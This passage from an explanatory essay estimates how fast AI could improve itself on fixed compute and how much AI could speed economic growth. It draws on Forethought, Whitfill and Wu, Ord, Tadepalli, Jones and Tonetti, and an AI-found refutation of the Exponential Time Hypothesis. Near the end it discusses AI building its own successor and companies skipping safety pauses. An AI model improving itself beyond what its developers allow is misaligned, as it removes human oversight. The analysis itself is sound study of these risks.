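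His data also show that a measure based on loss can miss large gains in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss before reinforcement learning, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. Teaching models to reason at length before answering was probably the most valuable new idea since the transformer, and none of the estimates based on loss include its effect. The idea also spread quickly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched o1 within months, apparently with less compute.

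### An algorithm that experts had missed

Language models may not be the best place to look for overlooked insights, since so many people work on them. A recent result in theoretical computer science shows how long a powerful algorithm can go undiscovered even when experts care about the problem.

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found methods for which each extra variable multiplies the work by only about 1.3. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no methods could bring this multiplier arbitrarily close to 1. Many computer scientists relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were also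 hard.

The hypothesis was wrong. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). There is an algorithm for 3-SAT whose multiplier approaches 1 as the problem grows. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reported that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

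The clearest effect so far has been on theory, where many results about the difficulty of other problems have lost their support. The refutation is about what happens as n grows without limit, so it may not help anyone compute something useful faster. For illustration, if the new algorithm took 2<sup>10n/log₂ n</sup> steps, it would overtake a method that takes 1.3<sup>n</sup> steps at around 90 million variables, where both would need a number of steps with about ten million digits. Engineers already solve many industrial problems with millions of variables by exploiting patterns in them, and a better worst-case guarantee needn't help with that. Training a neural network doesn't involve solving 3-SAT either, so the discovery doesn't directly make AI cheaper.

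The discovery shows that experts' failure to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, since many of them had come to assume there was nothing to find. But one surprise doesn't tell us how many others remain.

The way the discovery happened gives less support to the idea of a lone team with a secret, because two of the richest AI companies reached the same hidden insight at almost the same time. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and said that an unreleased Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human help on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published.

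## Whether software can keep accelerating itself on fixed compute

An AI that can find an algorithm experts had missed might also find better ways to build AI. For a foom on modest hardware, these improvements would have to keep coming faster without new chips, at least until the system could acquire more. Since 2025 several groups have studied whether this is possible, mostly using equations that economists developed for research in general. The answer depends heavily on a number called r, and estimates of r fall on both sides of the critical value.

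### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, explains the idea with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose its first two papers double its efficiency, so that after two months the same computer can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies will need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four copies then running will need four and a half months. The number of copies keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

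If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The number of copies doubles with each doubling in efficiency, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The economist Charles Jones published a more general equation for research in 1995:

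dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the more quickly new ideas get harder to find.

When AI does all the research on fixed compute, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>, and the growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. The growth rate therefore rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. (In the simple model used earlier to test Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, the exponent a equals 1 + λ − β.)

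Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so we can estimate r from past research.

Each doubling takes 2<sup>λ(1/r−1)</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 14 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
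| 1.2 | 27 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take about six months at r = 1.2 and four and a half years at r = 0.7. Even at 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months, which would be dramatic if the AIs already matched the best human researchers.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. At r = 1.2, an unlimited series of doublings would take about nine times as long in total as the first doubling. For the whole series to finish within a week, the first doubling would have to take about 18 hours or less.

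The table also assumes that a thousand researchers make progress a thousand times as fast as one. In practice they would get in each other's way and compete for compute. Forethought later allowed for both problems by using 0.3 in place of λ. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, then take 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 15.4 months at r = 0.7. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters much less for the first thousandfold improvement.

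### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates what would happen once a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research effort would rise 900-fold while compute stayed the same.

Five AI researchers estimated how much 900 times the usual research effort would speed up progress. Their direct answers implied that software would improve about ten times as fast, but when they considered each source of improvement separately, the figure was 28 times. A third estimate, based on researchers' guess that having a tenth of their usual compute would slow them by 40%, was 21 times. Forethought calculated 15 times from its own equation, but settled on a cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have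 made some of the easy improvements. None of the researchers had ever worked with that much research effort, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Forethought reached its estimate of r in several steps:

| Evidence or adjustment | r after this step |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AIs more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other later improvements help too | 4 |
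| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is close to a measurement, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The largest step doubles r because an AI company can use more efficient training to build a smarter AI instead of running more copies. Forethought based the size of this step on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without this step, the final estimate would be 0.6.

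Forethought's reduction for experiments is surprisingly small. Its equation gives researchers and compute equal weight, so if both had been growing equally fast, stopping the growth of compute should halve r and bring the final figure down to about 0.8. Forethought reduced r by only a quarter, mainly because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies haven't been able to run more experiments of that size over time.

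It then allowed r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, hence its estimate of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. With a median of 0.9, the same method would have given 45%. The estimate is therefore a reasonable way to express uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, but it is hardly evidence that acceleration is more likely than not.

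Forethought also estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen within one year. Much of that progress would come from the initial jump, so r wouldn't have to be above 1. Forethought puts the chance of ten years' progress in one year at about 20%, and thinks thirty years' worth would take a major change in how AI works.

Acceleration also can't last forever. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and assumes that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Starting from 1.2, r would drop below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits.

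Three years of AI progress in one year would transform the AI industry. Forethought estimates that this equals a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. But it is far slower than twenty orders of magnitude in a week, and the scenario starts with a company that already has enough chips to run an enormous number of AI researchers.

### How scarce experiments could stop the loop

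AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. A million brilliant AIs sharing one graphics card would spend most of their time waiting for results. The need for compute is therefore a particular problem for rapid self-improvement on modest hardware.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies:

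speed of progress = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Suppose the rate of progress is (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where K is compute and L is research effort, both set to 1 today. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, K stays at 1, and L grows without limit, then L<sup>−0.2</sup> approaches zero and the rate approaches (½)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. Even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold.

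Economists usually describe the same thing with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when compute is a bottleneck.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 900 times the effort | Speed with unlimited effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
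| 0 | 1 | 30 times | no limit |

A 30-fold speed-up may not be enough for a foom, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Once adding researchers no longer speeds up research, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that if ρ is −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, the loop would stop before efficiency rose tenfold.

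Forethought gives several reasons why compute should be less of a bottleneck in AI research:

- The economic estimates mostly come from cases in which the ratio of labor to equipment changed by about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the formula over several orders of magnitude.
- Businesses substitute more easily when they have time to reorganize, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganize their research in days.
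- The estimates count additional workers, but AIs would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.
- Researchers need only one route to better AI that doesn't use much compute, and there may be several.

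The argument that experiments will need less compute is the most important, because it means that the number of experiments can grow even if the amount of compute doesn't. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow along with the models. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed.

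Compute also grew during those years, which weakens that reply. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Progress may have continued because researchers kept getting larger machines on which to look for improvements.

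Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large machines because they expected to have larger machines every year. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute could instead look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much improvement such a search would find.

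Forethought concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would let the loop run for several orders of magnitude before compute slowed it much. It reached this range partly because lower values imply a maximum speed that seems implausible. But that judgment comes from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so it isn't independent of the estimates it is supposed to check. Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

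### Two models with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck in AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, this would suggest that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

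In their basic model, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers were good substitutes and there was no bottleneck. In their other model, the useful input was the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

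The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. Wages made up a falling share of research spending in both models. If companies spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace other things, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it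 did.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of model. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, software progress can explode on fixed compute only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Under that condition, a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

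Whitfill and Anson Ho argued later in 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than further calculations of this kind. Most of their estimates of r were above 1, but they didn't trust these numbers. For example, they measured research effort on language models by counting papers about language processing, which leaves out the work on images that inspired a technique used in the transformer. They estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If compute's share of spending matches its importance to research, adding researchers alone has only a third of the effect of adding both, and all their central estimates of r fall below 1.

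They proposed randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how much less those with small budgets discover. They also wanted to test how much progress comes from data, and whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Patel and Han have since done a small version of the data experiment. The full-scale test is the hardest because it costs as much as training a leading model.

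### Is the loop already strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked more directly how much each improvement in AI helps the people who make the next one. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Their condition multiplies three quantities: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much ability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with ability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without additional people or compute.

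They set the effect of research effort to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They based the effect of efficiency on Epoch AI's finding that multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must then multiply research effort by 2.7 again, which is about 15% more research productivity for each point.

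They estimated the actual effect from Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of around tenfold.

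The 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs compute. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency had been rising tenfold a year with the same inputs, as Ho guessed, the threshold would be only about 7% per point, and the loop would already be past it. If efficiency had been rising 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be 18%. Research inputs have probably also grown faster than the calculation assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency didn't speed up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

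The paper's formulas also allow a rough check that doesn't rely on what engineers say about themselves. If companies spend sensibly, the benefit of smarter AI depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older estimates of how well a smarter model can replace a larger number of copies imply that this share would have to be at least half for the loop to sustain itself. Companies don't publish the share, but it is probably well below half because experiments use so much of their compute.

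Both calculations suggest that progress on fixed compute would have slowed in mid-2026, but they don't show that this will remain true. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably help much more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger and might soon sustain itself.

The acceleration could also get stronger for a while and then weaken. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, making fuller use of the chip can at most double its speed. And as AI makes some parts of training more efficient, the parts it can't improve soon take up nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, which would look like the beginning of a foom until the easy gains ran out.

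### Going round the loop takes time

Many of these equations predict infinite ability on a definite date. Hardly anyone takes this literally, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that the equations have a more basic problem than ignoring physical limits. They assume that an AI benefits from each improvement immediately, when in reality it must first finish designing and training a successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

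If there is a shortest possible generation time, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, so ability stays finite however much each one improves on the last. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If generations take 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Yudkowsky's chip designers reached infinite speed after three years because their generation times halved in this way. If generations instead take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit.

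The growth rate could still rise enormously without ability becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30%. Ability then grows faster than any exponential curve but never reaches infinity. So even if the growth rate keeps rising, data from a limited period can't show whether ability will become infinite.

Ord expects some loops to remain slow. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, training a better model can take months, and developing new machines to make chips can take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over from people, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

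If each generation takes a month, capability can grow by twenty orders of magnitude in two years only if each generation is about seven times as capable as the last. The same growth in a week, with one generation a day, would require each to be about 700 times as capable as the last. Yudkowsky's figure of two to six orders of magnitude would require capability to multiply by about two to seven each day for a week. If training takes months, as it does for leading models now, a foom within a week could happen only through changes that don't require training a new model, or within a single training run, as Byrnes imagines.

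Ord also points out that most of these models describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than smarter. They show how the number of AI researchers at a company could explode while their ability stayed the same. He regards this as a lower limit, because an AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more useful.

### More copies and more abilities

Extra copies don't help with work that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard equation, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does.

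Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, because a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

If AI's capability lags behind its efficiency, the work that only people can do limits the pace of research. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, AI that could do half the tasks would speed up research at most sixfold, even with unlimited copies. The limit would be about 370-fold at 90% of the tasks and about 130,000-fold at 99%. If efficiency lags behind capability, AI can do more kinds of work over time, but the same compute has to cover all of them.

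This gives two versions of r, both of which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency version at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). For the capability version, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to more compute, he gets 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

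When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of cases. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

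His comparison with earlier estimates shows how little agreement there is:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, with other evidence | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought's adjusted figure | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

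The high figure for capability is the most doubtful. It comes from 96 tasks and assumes that research tasks are hard for AI only because they take a long time. As Ord notes, even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack the creativity to invent the next transformer. If AI still can't do a small part of research for reasons unrelated to length, people remain a bottleneck, and the 60% rule fails when it matters most.

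Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Including a shortage of compute for either would make an explosion less likely, so his results don't resolve Whitfill and Wu's harder case.

### How well AI does AI research

By 2026, AI companies were publishing tests of how much of this work their models can do. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems. The test questions also differ from the problems that come up in training a real language model.

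Tasks that AI does poorly, such as debugging, can greatly limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. The gain becomes large only when very little is left for people to do, so a sudden speed-up could still follow years of modest ones.

Paying for more AI work doesn't necessarily help much either. When METR let AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT's training, their gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this part of the loop is weak for now. The 100-fold increase in AI coding work at OpenAI may therefore have produced far less than a 100-fold increase in discoveries.

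Whether AI can choose good experiments matters even more when compute is fixed. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill, describes "research taste" as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

Better taste would ease the compute bottleneck but not remove it. In the formula with ρ at −0.2, the maximum speed rises in proportion to the useful experiments a company can run. If AI learned twice as much as people do from the same compute, the maximum would rise from 32 to 64. An AI whose taste kept improving could keep raising the maximum, but nobody knows how far taste can improve.

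Results on tests of research judgment are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In TASTE, another Anthropic test, a model must pick which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time at its highest effort, compared with about 77% for people and 50% for guessing. The models may be better at choosing the next experiment in a well-defined project than at judging which projects are worth starting.

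Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Even then, AI could keep improving itself at full speed only if the company that owned it allowed this. Forethought assumes in its model that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe or to let people understand its discoveries. In September 2026, when OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

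## From better AI to faster economic growth

People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. Charles Jones (2026) uses this comparison in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to explain why AI could improve enormously while growth hardly changes, though he also thinks growth could well accelerate. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, computers and the internet arrived. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

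Economists on both sides agree that if machines could do every job, including building more machines, standard models imply far faster growth than people have ever seen. They disagree mostly about how long the last jobs will take to automate, and how much those jobs will hold back the rest of the economy in the meantime.

### Workers that companies can build

A growing economy can pay for more machines, but it can't order more people. Extra machines become less useful when there aren't enough people to work with them, and this normally keeps growth in check. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what changes if machines can fully replace people:

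output = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, A is how much one machine produces in a year, and B is how much one person produces. If we measure output in machines, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5 and owners put half of all output into new machines. The number of machines then grows by at least 25% a year, before wear and tear, however few people there are. If research also keeps raising A, the growth rate keeps rising.

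*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against such an acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They estimate that an AI worker would need about $15,000 of computing hardware, assuming that matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. They calculate that if companies could buy AI workers as good as the average American at that price, saving a fifth of output would be enough for 30% growth, even without new technology.

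The result depends heavily on how much a brain computes, which nobody knows. In this model, a tenfold rise in the cost of an AI worker cuts growth about fivefold. The table applies this ratio to other estimates of the brain's computation.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,500 | 150% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | $15,000 | 30% |
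| 10<sup>16</sup> | $150,000 | 6% |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | $1.5 million | 1% |

The last row uses Cannell's estimate for graphics cards. The model also ignores wear and tear, which could cancel out growth as slow as that in the bottom two rows. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a cost that is too high now may not stay that way.

Research adds to the effect. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that r, the return to research, is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, so doubling the total research done so far would raise productivity by about 25%. Machines and other capital account for roughly a third of production today, so doubling both machines and research, but not people, would raise output by only 57%, which isn't enough to double both again. But if machines could do everything except replace natural resources, which account for less than 5% of income, the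 same two doublings would raise output by about 140%, more than enough for another round.

Growth could be very fast even if research didn't speed up and the supply of land stayed fixed. Trammell and Korinek's formula for this case divides the growth rate of technology by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't build. If technology improves by 1% a year and that share is two thirds, as it roughly is now, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If the share falls to 5%, output grows by 20% a year.

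### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections. For instance, governments could restrict AI, or people could insist on buying from other people. Land, energy or equipment could run short. AI might not reliably do what its users intend, or it might take over jobs too gradually to cause a surge. They took regulation seriously, but thought stopping the acceleration would generally take lasting global cooperation, because AI would be so profitable and keeps getting cheaper to train.

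The review mainly criticized the other objections for rarely including numbers. This is a good point, because an obstacle that limits growth to 40% a year would still allow explosive growth. But the criticism also applies to the case for explosive growth, since nobody has tested the models on an economy that grows anywhere near that fast. The review concluded that a tenfold acceleration was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. It gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century.

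Earlier estimates were similar. Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth might rise from 4.3% to about 40% a year once machines could do most jobs. In 2021 Tom Davidson gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. At 30% to 40% growth a year, the economy would double every two to two and a half years. That is extremely fast by historical standards but much slower than the doubling every week to month that Hanson got from growth modes.

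Trammell and Korinek describe a reason growth might not explode even if the technology allowed it. A company that invents a better product profits from it only until a competitor invents something better. If AI made inventions come much faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, so companies might not invest in research. This would matter less to a single project that improved its AI for its own use, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the project wouldn't depend on selling each improvement.

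### AI that automates only research

A company might automate research long before robots can cook, build or nurse. Automating research alone could raise long-run growth surprisingly little. If people still do all the other work and r is about a third, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With the population growing by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

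Growth could be much faster for a while, though. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as the brain, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has about that many human researchers now, and the number of virtual researchers that Nvidia chips could run had been doubling every ten months. If each virtual researcher needed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the same chips could run only 100,000.

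The return to research also varies a lot between fields. It is about 5 for computer chips, assuming that progress in chips doesn't depend on progress elsewhere. A company that ran many copies of its best AI researcher might raise the return for the whole economy to about 0.6. Research may also need information that only the real economy can provide, such as how a new material holds up in use, in which case a million AI scientists would eventually have to wait for it.

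The temporary boom matters most if the researchers use it to invent machines that can do the remaining jobs. Automating research would then speed up growth indirectly, by bringing about full automation sooner.

### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, and better engines would not have prevented it. Economists call parts like those seals weak links. Weak links also explain why an economy can get much better at some tasks without becoming much richer.

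Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of automation. Production requires many different tasks, and an abundance of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If machines are plentiful, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year. Automation can therefore continue for a century without speeding up growth.

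Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a similar model to ask what would happen if some tasks became perfect, so that they cost nothing and never ran short. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, and all other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the economy behaves like a job whose steps come one after another: if 99% of the steps suddenly take no time, people can do the job a hundred times as often.

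| Share of the economy that becomes perfect | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | up 2% | up 5% | up 17% |
| One third | up 19% | up 50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | up 35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti mainly use, the gain would be less than 1%. To multiply output by a thousand, AI would have to perfect 99.9% of the economy if the elasticity is 0.5, and 99.99999% if it is 0.3.

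The example doesn't let anyone change jobs, which understates the gains. Jones and Tonetti suppose that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of the economy, or half of all pay. If AI did all of it perfectly and those workers were just as good at other jobs, there would be twice as many people to do the remaining work. By the same formula, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, and would double at 0.5. These gains are large, but still much less than tenfold.

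Tasks that machines can't do could limit output and still allow a decade of explosive growth. Suppose machines can never do 5% of tasks, perhaps because people want a human teacher for their young children, but AI makes output from the other 95% effectively unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output would rise 20-fold and then almost stop growing. If that rise took ten years, growth would average 35% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise only 3.6-fold, or about 14% a year over the same period.

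### A slow explosion

How fast growth accelerates in this kind of model depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated this from history by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in several American industries and judge how automated each one was in different years. They calculated that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

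This is a creative way to measure something that no statistical office records, but it relies heavily on a chatbot's judgment. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the evidence that machines improved faster than people almost disappears, because the minimum gap between their rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In their simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth in income per person rises only to 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones presented newer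 figures in which growth in this scenario reaches 13%.

The slow scenario is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback into one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. They estimate 0.95, which implies that growth would rise extremely slowly to 19% a year. If the number were 0.9, growth would level off at 9%. A small error in the estimate could therefore greatly change long-run growth while making little difference for decades. In this scenario, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether or not machines will ever be able to do everything, so we can't tell from growth statistics whether they will.

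*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that the model underestimates how general AI will be. It gives 2040 as the date for Jones's 13% figure and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links.

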